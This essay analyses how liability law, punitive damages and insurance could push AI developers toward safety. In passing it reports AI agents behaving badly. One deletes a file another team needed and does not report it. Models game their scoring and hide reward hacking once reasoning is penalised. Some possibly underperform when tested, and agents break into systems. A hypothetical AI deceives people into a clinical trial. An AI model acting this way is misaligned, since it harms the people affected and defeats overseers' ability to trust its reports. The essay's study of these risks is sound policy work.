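Outsiders can test a released model without anyone's permission, and this is getting easier. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent games its scoring instead of doing the job properly. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and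 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

An insurer could use a difference that large, but the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and a customer may give an agent thousands of kinds of tasks. The main argument for such tests is the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). That argument is plausible, but a model that behaves well when little is at stake may still behave badly when it has more to gain. It may also recognize that it is being tested. Google's report has a section on this possibility and on whether the model deliberately underperformed.

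Enforcing a measure can also make it less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google found in October 2026 that when a small training run penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks it carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (company safety report, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). If an insurer gave discounts for clean reasoning, developers would have a reason to train for it, and the insurer might end up insuring models that cheat just as often but no longer mention it. A discount for owning an oximeter carried no such risk, because it couldn't affect the device's readings.

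### Safeguards that pass more easily

Some ordinary safeguards are much easier to check. An auditor can pick a day at random and ask for the log of what an agent did. To check access controls, the auditor can log in as a junior employee and try to open the customer database. Age protections are just as easy to test, at least in part, by opening an account as a 14-year-old and seeing whether the chatbot discusses suicide. Such a test would be a fairer way to settle the dispute over OpenAI's parental controls than comparing its advertisements with Florida's complaint.

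Most of these precautions are also cheap relative to the harm they address. Storing logs costs little, and a company that runs agents should probably keep them even if they help with only a small share of incidents. Like a capnograph, which can reveal a misplaced breathing tube but can't move it, a log can help prevent harm only if someone notices the problem in time. After an injury, it can also help the victim find out what happened.

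Certification schemes bundle checks of this kind. The best-known attempt in insurance is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says it covers, among other things, access controls, safeguards against data leaks, and attempts to hijack the agent through prompt injection. Auditors review a company every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which matters because agents change often. Insurers could use such a certificate much as the Massachusetts insurer used an anesthesiologist's promise to follow the ASA standards, with the advantage that somebody has tested the agent.

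Established organizations have started to take part. The standards body BSI handles the part of the audit that covers a company's policies and operational controls. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

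Still, AIUC-1 doesn't have a professional society like the ASA behind it. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality site, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. An audit can confirm that the controls exist and that the agent resisted the attacks the testers tried, but it will take years of insurance claims to learn whether certified agents cause less harm.

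AIUC-1 is also aimed mainly at the risks businesses face when they deploy AI agents. Suppose an airline gets its booking agent certified. The auditor can check whether the agent leaks passengers' data or can be tricked into giving away tickets, and a good result should make the airline cheaper to insure. But the airline probably doesn't have the weights of the model behind its agent, so the auditor can't check how well the developer protects them from theft.

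## Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe, and does it matter if it could not?

When a jury awarded $4.586 million to the woman injured at the Washington Hospital Center, nobody seems to have doubted that the hospital could pay. Most malpractice payments fall within the limits of the defendant's insurance policy, and a large hospital has other money. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any policy covers and more than any company is worth. If a model helped somebody kill a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million (US agencies use a somewhat higher figure when they weigh safety rules), the damages would be $10 trillion, about two million times the award against the hospital.

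Most of the victims' families would never see that money, and the shortfall also weakens the developer's reasons to be careful beforehand.

### A worthwhile precaution that the firm declines

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model of judgment-proof firms in 1986. A firm spends *x* on precautions, and this determines the yearly probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the cost of precautions plus the expected harm to be as small as possible, so it would choose *x* to minimize

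x + p(x)h

A firm with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*, whatever a court awards. Under strict liability it therefore minimizes

x + p(x) min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are the same. If it can't, it ignores everything beyond *y* and spends too little on precautions.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 billion in harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would cut this chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, so for society the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.25 billion a year, and it declines. It would also decline if the harm were $5 trillion, because it would still have only $50 billion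 to lose.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution has behaved reasonably and owes nothing, even if the catastrophe happens. The precaution therefore saves it the full 1% of what it could lose instead of half a percent.

| Most the developer can lose | Yearly saving from the $1 billion precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
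| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $500 billion or more | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Under strict liability, a developer would take this precaution only if it had more than $200 billion to lose, while under negligence $100 billion would be enough. This is somewhat awkward for people who favor strict liability because they worry about catastrophes. But negligence has this advantage only if a jury can tell that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution, and with catastrophic risks it often couldn't.

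Trout mentions a complication noticed by the economist Randolph Beard. Money a firm spends on precautions is money its victims can't collect after an accident, so a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it gets part of its precautions for free. In theory, it might even be too careful. But the discount depends on how likely the accident is. In the example, it is 0.5% of the $1 billion, or $5 million, which is too little to change the firm's decision.

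Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on oil and gas drilling, that found strong signs of judgment-proof firms taking less care.

### Which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment?

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose this amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

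Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions and stock market values in the trillions. The startups were another matter. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and its yearly revenue was running at about $2 billion, so the judgment would have equaled ten years of revenue. Trout thought it could plausibly go bankrupt, although it might have been able to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which had a valuation of $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. Its investors might have rescued it or tried to get out. He considered Elon Musk's xAI safer, partly because Musk was worth around $374 billion. (That would help victims only if Musk chose to pay, since shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts.)

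Anthropic has become much richer since then. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Even before the sale, the company had $131 billion on hand, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's count (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but part of that went to existing shareholders who sold alongside the company.

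*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. A $20 billion judgment would now equal about three and a half months of revenue and 15% of the cash Anthropic had before the sale. The judgment would hurt Anthropic, but the company would very likely survive.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June. OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so outsiders know less about its finances, but a company that investors valued at $300 billion in early 2025 could probably find $20 billion. So the best-known startups have probably joined the companies that pass Trout's test.

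Smaller developers may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. In 2025 Mistral was worth about $6 billion, and Cohere's revenue was running at about $100 million a year. A foreign developer with plenty of money can also be judgment-proof in practice. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with few assets in their own country. An American injured by somebody using Moonshot's downloadable Kimi model could face this problem.

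But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. If it cost $500 billion, Anthropic's cash would not be nearly enough, and the company would have to borrow or sell shares just after its product had caused a disaster. It has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on computing. If it went bankrupt and canceled those contracts, its suppliers could claim their losses from the same assets as the victims, and any lenders with collateral would be paid first.

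Shavell's model depends on how much the owners could lose, which is not quite the same as how much victims could collect. Anthropic's shareholders have about $1.5 trillion to lose, and much of that could disappear without a lawsuit if customers left or the government shut the company down. They would therefore take the $1 billion precaution in the example.

The gap returns when the harm exceeds the value of the company. If the harm were $10 trillion, cutting its annual probability by half a percentage point would be worth $50 billion a year to society but at most $7.5 billion a year to the owners. They would reject a precaution that cost $10 billion a year, even though it would be worth five times that to society.

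### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn buyers about its risks, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that no single insurer may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either. Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

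Lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over one that the company left out. The warning is therefore not a forecast. But the arithmetic supports it. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, roughly their assets minus what they already expect to pay out, at $1.1 trillion. This has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else. A $500 billion loss would use up nearly half of it, and a $10 trillion loss would exceed it nine times over. (Existing policies also exclude many of the losses that a catastrophe would involve.)

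Insurance has already fallen short for a much smaller loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full amount. Semafor had reported in October 2025 that Anthropic would pay some of the money from its own funds. It also reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though that figure was disputed. Cover of $300 million would pay 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment.

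The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers. These are promises to cover someone else's legal losses without limit. AI companies commonly give indemnities to business customers who worry about copyright suits. If a catastrophe led to suits against Anthropic's customers as well as Anthropic, those customers could claim their losses from Anthropic, competing with the injured for its money.

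Shavell's model assumes a firm that cares only about money, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect most of the board. These arrangements might lead Anthropic to take precautions that the model predicts it would decline.

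But the prospectus also warns that holding a model back for more safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A few weeks later the company announced its six-week training delay, so he may have been slightly too pessimistic.

### Would a richer developer be more careful?

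Trout used to think the main problem with developers' incentives was that they could not pay the full damages for a catastrophe. By the end of his 2025 analysis he had changed his mind, to his own surprise. He asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that they would not run their companies much differently.

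He thinks other pressures matter at least as much, and the $1 billion precaution shows how they work. If the developer had $500 billion in assets, it could pay for all the harm and should accept the precaution.

The first pressure is competition between developers. If the precaution delays a model and customers worth $5 billion move to a competitor, the precaution costs the developer $6 billion in total. The $5 billion isn't a loss to society, because the competitor gains it. But the developer still loses that money, so it declines a precaution that would save it only $2.5 billion.

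Overconfidence has the same effect as a lack of assets. If the developer believes both probabilities are a tenth of their true size, it expects to save $0.25 billion, the same as the developer that had only $50 billion to lose. Trout thinks startup founders, who tend to be optimists, are likely to make this kind of error, and that the race may favor developers who make it. The company that builds the most powerful system first is probably also one that underestimated the danger.

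Safety spending can also have spillovers, meaning benefits that go to other companies. If the $1 billion pays for research that makes every developer's models safer, the company that funded it gets only its own share of the benefit, so each developer would prefer to let another pay. Trout argues that much of the safety research needed for more capable models is of this kind, although ordinary reliability work is not, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

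His direct evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is fairly thin. He points to reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. None of this shows how much of the neglect comes from competition and how much from limited liability.

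Anthropic's last two years are a rough test of Trout's view. A $20 billion judgment might have bankrupted the company in 2025 but wouldn't now. If fear of paying damages were the main influence on its behavior, Anthropic should have become more willing to bear the cost of precautions alone. Instead, in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone, citing competition. This fits Trout's view better than Shavell's model, but it isn't conclusive, because the models also became far more capable over the same period, which raised the rewards of staying ahead.

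Trout also considers whether a government that regards AI as vital to the economy or national security might rescue a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster, or give it favorable loans and contracts. He isn't sure how likely this is. The companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seem to have received little help of this kind, although they did rely on the government's emergency response. A catastrophe could just as easily lead to a crackdown, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. A developer that expects a crackdown has an extra reason to be careful.

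Trout's argument is persuasive for losses of around $20 billion, but not for much larger ones. Even a company as valuable as Anthropic could pay only 15% of a $10 trillion harm. It would therefore have no financial reason to weigh the other 85%, whether or not it was racing or overconfident. Overconfidence multiplies the effect of limited assets. An owner who would pay only 15% of the damages and believes the danger is a tenth of its true size acts as if the expected harm were 1.5% of the real figure.

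### Harms that leave nobody to sue

Some harms are so large that the developer's assets hardly matter. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser disaster might leave no functioning courts. In his law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios like these, where compensation isn't feasible.

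Developers' executives would die too, which gives them a reason for care apart from lawsuits. But each of them weighs the loss of one life, or one family, out of eight billion, while the company gets most of the rewards of success. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Amodei still builds it, so the fear of death evidently isn't enough to stop him. By his own reasoning this isn't reckless, since he expects others to build it anyway.

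Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts sometimes award these damages on top of compensation, normally to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that shows it could have done far more. The developer would then pay for both the injury and the uninsurable risk it had created.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough willing participants. Instead of reporting this, it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted it to deceive anyone. The injured participants could sue for ordinary damages. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do much more harm.

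In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that developers should expect to pay about as much in damages as they expect to cause in harm. In its simplest form, this means dividing the harm that courts could never collect for, *h* − *y*, by the number of near misses, *N*, that one would expect for each catastrophe:

punitive damages per near miss = (h − y) / N

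The developer with $50 billion would leave $450 billion unpaid after a $500 billion catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each should carry $450 million in punitive damages. At a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the developer can expect ten near misses and $4.5 billion in punitive damages a year. If the $1 billion precaution also halves the number of near misses, it saves the developer $2.25 billion of this. With the $0.25 billion from before, the developer saves $2.5 billion, the same as society does. This is more than the precaution costs, so the developer now takes it.

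This is an elegant solution, but it requires many near misses. With only ten per catastrophe, the developer would owe $45 billion in punitive damages for each, nearly everything it owns. With five, it couldn't pay even once. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, as Trout puts it, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil thinks governments may have to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs.

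Break-ins by agents, such as those at the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face, suggest that one kind of near miss is common. But many of these incidents did too little damage to support a lawsuit, and courts normally award punitive damages only on top of compensation for a real injury. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for the cost of cleaning up. A lawsuit over the false tip to the Philadelphia police would recover nothing, however revealing the incident was. Near misses on the way to a bioweapon may also be much rarer, or at least harder to notice.

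A developer could also get rid of the near misses without reducing the risk, by training its models not to do the small, visible things that lead to lawsuits while leaving whatever made them dangerous. In a small training run that Google reported in October 2026, a penalty on a model's written reasoning raised the share of its cheating that it didn't mention, which is a worrying precedent. Weil agrees that this is a potential problem, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. That seems the right condition, but a court would need to know which precautions do both, and AI researchers often don't know this.

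The court would also have to estimate the risk. If its estimate could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction, as in the earlier example of an AI-assisted attack, a court that should award $450 million could award anywhere from about $6 million to $36 billion. Weil wants technical researchers to develop better methods. Until they do, a developer would have trouble predicting what a near miss would cost it.

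### Would the courts allow it?

American law doesn't currently permit what Weil proposes, and he says so himself. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, names the strict limits on punitive damages as one of the two main ways in which current law falls short. (The other is that victims have to prove negligence.)

Most states allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or consciously disregarded a serious danger, and many require especially clear proof of it. Weil would charge a developer damages for the risk it created even if it had taken every known precaution, so the developer would be paying for the risk more than being punished for its conduct.

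A plaintiff could try to meet the existing test by quoting the developer. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it can't claim it was unaware of the danger. But it would answer that it isn't disregarding the danger, because it publishes its worries, tests its models and builds safeguards. A jury would probably agree unless it saw evidence of something worse, such as an executive overruling the safety team.

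The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car had been secretly repainted, harm the jury valued at $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If a participant in Weil's clinical trial had suffered $1 million in injuries, the $450 million award would be 450 times the compensation. A court that capped the award at nine times the compensation would allow $9 million, or 2% of what the formula requires.

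An older case gives Weil some support. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times the $19,000 injury. Several justices reasoned that the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. This reasoning resembles the idea of a near miss because it compares the award with the harm that might have happened.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. The jury may consider the danger to others only in judging how badly the defendant behaved. Almost all of the risk in Weil's formula falls on people outside the lawsuit. The clinical trial participant's share of the expected harm would be tiny, because the larger catastrophe might have killed everyone else too.

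Congress or a state legislature could abolish the malice requirement for AI developers, but not the constitutional limit, so Weil's awards would also need the Supreme Court to treat a near miss with AI differently from a repainted car. Even then, insurers might not cover the awards, because California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless that changed, the developer would pay the $450 million itself, and its insurer would have no more reason than before to investigate the near miss.

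## Do insurers have the leverage over AI developers that they had over anesthesiologists?

An insurer that knows which safeguards it wants still has to get its customers to adopt them. CRICO, Harvard's malpractice insurer, could do this because its customers both needed and owned it. Frontier AI developers buy so little insurance that they could mostly ignore an insurer's advice, though the businesses that use their models can't do so as easily.

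### Where CRICO's hold came from

An anesthesiologist could hardly work without malpractice insurance, because hospitals generally don't let uninsured doctors treat patients. The premium was also a heavy cost for one person. The JUA, a joint underwriting association that insured many Massachusetts doctors outside Harvard, had charged anesthesiologists more than $24,000 a year. Trout notes that regulators typically allow such associations only where the ordinary insurance market has failed, so many of these doctors probably couldn't get insurance elsewhere.

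CRICO's greatest leverage came from being owned by the hospitals it insured. If an anesthetist at one Harvard hospital injured a patient, the money came from the hospitals' shared insurer, so each hospital had a reason to care how the others' doctors worked. The hospitals' department chiefs could order an anesthetist to stay in the room, and could find out if she hadn't. CRICO's director of loss prevention therefore only had to persuade the chiefs, and CRICO didn't need to cancel anyone's policy.

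### A captive with one owner

Large technology companies own captive insurers too, but theirs are usually pure captives, which insure only the parent company. Google and Microsoft already use them, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A company can have ordinary reasons for using a captive, such as to avoid paying another insurer's profit margin, get a policy written for its own needs and tell outsiders less about its business.

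Suppose Google's captive wanted Google DeepMind to delay a model. It could threaten to raise the premium, but the money would stay inside the same corporate group. It could threaten to refuse cover, but the parent controls it and could overrule it. Trout adds that an ordinary insurer has to protect its financial rating, or customers will go elsewhere. A pure captive has no outside customers to lose, so if its parent wants to take more risk, it will probably accept a lower rating. (It still has to meet the regulators' minimum rules on solvency.)

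A pure captive could still help by collecting incident records from the whole company and looking for common causes, as the Harvard committee did with CRICO's files. Captives also often pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and a reinsurer with its own money at stake could demand safeguards. But a rich parent company could keep the risk itself if it found those demands inconvenient.

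### What insurers offer AI companies in 2026

For years, ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI. They covered injuries that a business caused, so they might well have covered an injury caused by its chatbot. Insurers call this silent cover. It gives them no influence over safety, because an underwriter who hasn't thought about the chatbot won't ask how it works. According to a July 2026 report cited by CSIS, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC, the startup behind the AIUC-1 standard, wrote the report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

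Customers can't rely on silent cover either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not pay for what a rogue agent does.

Insurers have begun to remove silent cover. Since January 1, 2026, they have been able to add Verisk's standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk writes policy forms for much of the American industry. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state insurance commissioners had reportedly approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff had mentioned AI. In July Verisk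 confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Some insurers may never apply these clauses. AIG has secured the right to use one but says it has no current plans to.

An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage gives up its influence over how customers use AI. The JUA offered anesthesiologists lower premiums for monitoring their patients, but an exclusion offers customers nothing for being careful.

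A few specialists do offer such a bargain. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as an error rate, and pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers failures such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), up to $25 million per customer. AIUC covers up to $50 million, a loss Anthropic could pay with less than seven hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

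Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, worked out which AI risks insurers say they will cover. Using threat catalogs current to May 2026, they compared 55 threats with a total of 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with any position |
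|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Exclusion | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None found, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | |

The 52.7% overstates coverage. The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, regardless of the contract's terms, and Leung and colleagues call the result an upper bound. More than half of the 26 entries were also products or add-ons designed for AI, which many companies don't have. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, looked instead at eight standard types of corporate policy and 14 kinds of AI risk. CSIS reports that the association found 90 of the 112 combinations excluded, though some of these exclusions are unsurprising, since a policy for employment disputes isn't meant to cover patent suits.

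The new insurance products mostly address everyday failures. Nine are advertised as covering intellectual property infringement and eight as covering hallucinations. None covers the combined losses if one widely used model failed and thousands of businesses made claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

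Existing policies almost certainly exclude several kinds of catastrophe as well. Trout lists warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an agent shut down a power grid, the developer's insurer could refuse to pay under the infrastructure exclusion. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it. With a limit of $5 million per claim, a data breach that led to 50 lawsuits would cost the insurer only $5 million. An insurer that won't pay for a catastrophe has no financial reason to ask how the developer would prevent one.

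### How much safety could a discount buy?

American law doesn't require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause. When they do buy such insurance, the premium is small compared with the rest of their spending.

Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover, the most that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Insurers told Trout that they might charge around 6–10% of a policy's limit for catastrophic AI risks, if they offered cover at all. At 10%, the premium would be $30 million a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, so the premium would have been at most 0.6% of that budget, which has presumably grown a great deal since.

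By 1990, an anesthesiologist who kept to the JUA's agreement was paying about 43% less than the original premium. The table applies the same percentage discount to the developer's premium and compares the savings with the cost of the safeguards. The $1 billion cost of the developer's safeguards is again an invented figure.

| | Massachusetts anesthesiologist, 1990 | Developer with $300 million of cover |
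|---|---|---|
| Original yearly premium | $24,268 | $30 million |
| Yearly saving | About $10,500 | About $13 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $10,100 for an oximeter and a capnograph | $1 billion |
| Saving as a share of the cost | 104% | 1.3% |

The comparison slightly overstates the JUA's leverage, since part of the saving came from a lower rate that followed better claims, and the hospital often bought the monitors. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. A developer might keep better logs or pay for another round of outside testing to get a $13 million discount, but it wouldn't delay a frontier model for one.

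Insurers could also refuse to cover a careless developer. Trout says that companies practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses, so losing them would be a nuisance. But large businesses have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and CSIS reports that these businesses routinely accept contract terms from them that they would refuse from any other supplier. A customer that badly wants the best model would probably accept a rich developer's promise to pay instead of an insurance certificate.

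### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Insurers have already tried to make customers more careful with a fast-changing digital technology. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, began in the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risks, and expect insurers to have at least as much trouble with many kinds of AI.

Cyber insurers started with poor data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. As insurers built up their own claims records, attackers changed tactics. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

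Insurers also relied on questionnaires when they should have inspected. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had set it up badly. An insurer that asked to look more closely might lose the customer to one that didn't. Because underwriters couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones, they set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often got no discount. The JUA had an easier job because it only had to check whether an anesthesiologist had a capnograph.

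Even after paying many claims, insurers often couldn't tell which precautions worked. This was partly their own doing. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and the lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, in case a plaintiff gets hold of the record. Trout agrees that this happens, and says some lawyers have even stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked. The insurer may save money in court, but the company doesn't find out how the attackers got in. CRICO did the opposite when it opened its files to the Harvard committee. (It helped that those claims were closed, so candor could no longer lose the case.)

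Cyber insurers also worry about many customers suffering losses at once. Thousands of companies depend on Windows or Amazon's cloud services, and a successful attack on either could cause more damage than insurers can cover. Insurers have therefore limited how much cyber risk they take on and made customers pay a large share of each loss. An anesthesia accident injured one patient, but AI poses the same problem as cyber risk because many businesses use the same few models.

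Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that under conditions like these, insurers help customers limit their liability without making accidents less likely. They would rather have regulators require AI companies to report incidents than wait for insurers to collect the data.

Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the big cloud providers, and insurers now agree on which basic controls to require. They also make money. In 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected.

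The profits show that insurers charged enough, but not that their customers became harder to hack. The scanning is better evidence for his view, since an insurer that can see a weakness can insist on a repair. He points out that insurers can also test AI systems directly and quite cheaply by attacking them to see what goes wrong, which they couldn't do with a nuclear reactor.

Insurers are less able to assess the most dangerous models, because developers often restrict who can use them. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers without access to such models "price uncertainty rather than risk".

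### When insurers do make customers safer

In his 2025 analysis, Trout tries to explain why insurance has reduced harm in some industries and not in others. He works for AIUC, so he has a professional interest in the answer, but he finished the research before joining and the company didn't pay for it. He also sees little reason for governments to intervene in the market for small and medium AI risks, where AIUC does business, so his conclusions don't simply favor his employer.

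He argues that insurance can reduce harm only if customers were already taking too little care. If a company took the right amount of care, insuring its losses could only make it less careful. He thinks frontier developers take much less care than they should because they are racing one another, they are overconfident, and the benefits of their safety research spill over to others.

Trout also thinks AI developers underinvest in the industry's shared reputation. The backlash after the Three Mile Island accident hit the whole American nuclear industry, not just the company that ran the plant. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly hurt all the others. Each developer would therefore like its competitors to be careful, but has less reason to pay for its own precautions.

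An insurer that covered several developers wouldn't care which of them won the race, and it would save money if research made all of them safer. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house gets nothing for the protection it gives her neighbors, but a company that insures the whole street saves on claims from all the houses.

He expects much less from insurance against accidents that hurt the developer's own customers. Those customers can switch to another product, so the developer already has a reason to fix the problem. People who have never bought from the developer can't punish it that way.

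How hard an insurer works to understand and reduce a risk depends largely on how much it could lose. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. With small risks, an insurer can spend little at first, wait for claims and adjust its prices. If a single accident could bankrupt the insurer, it has to study the danger beforehand. An insurer can also afford to send engineers to a few large customers, but not to thousands of small ones.

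Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes seems to have made companies more careless about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have reduced the harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants' liability to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the inspections.

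Two facts weaken the nuclear example. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plant operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout admits that skeptics have a point here, although it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without the insurer. Nuclear plants also had a federal regulator that could take away their licenses, so operators might have taken some of the same care without an insurer.

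### Why a sole insurer might prefer low standards

The fire insurance argument suggests that a single insurer for all frontier developers would be best. But Trout warns that under negligence law, such an insurer could gain from keeping the industry's standards low. Because courts rely heavily on industry custom, the insurer may pay nothing for an accident that a safeguard would have prevented if no developer had adopted that safeguard.

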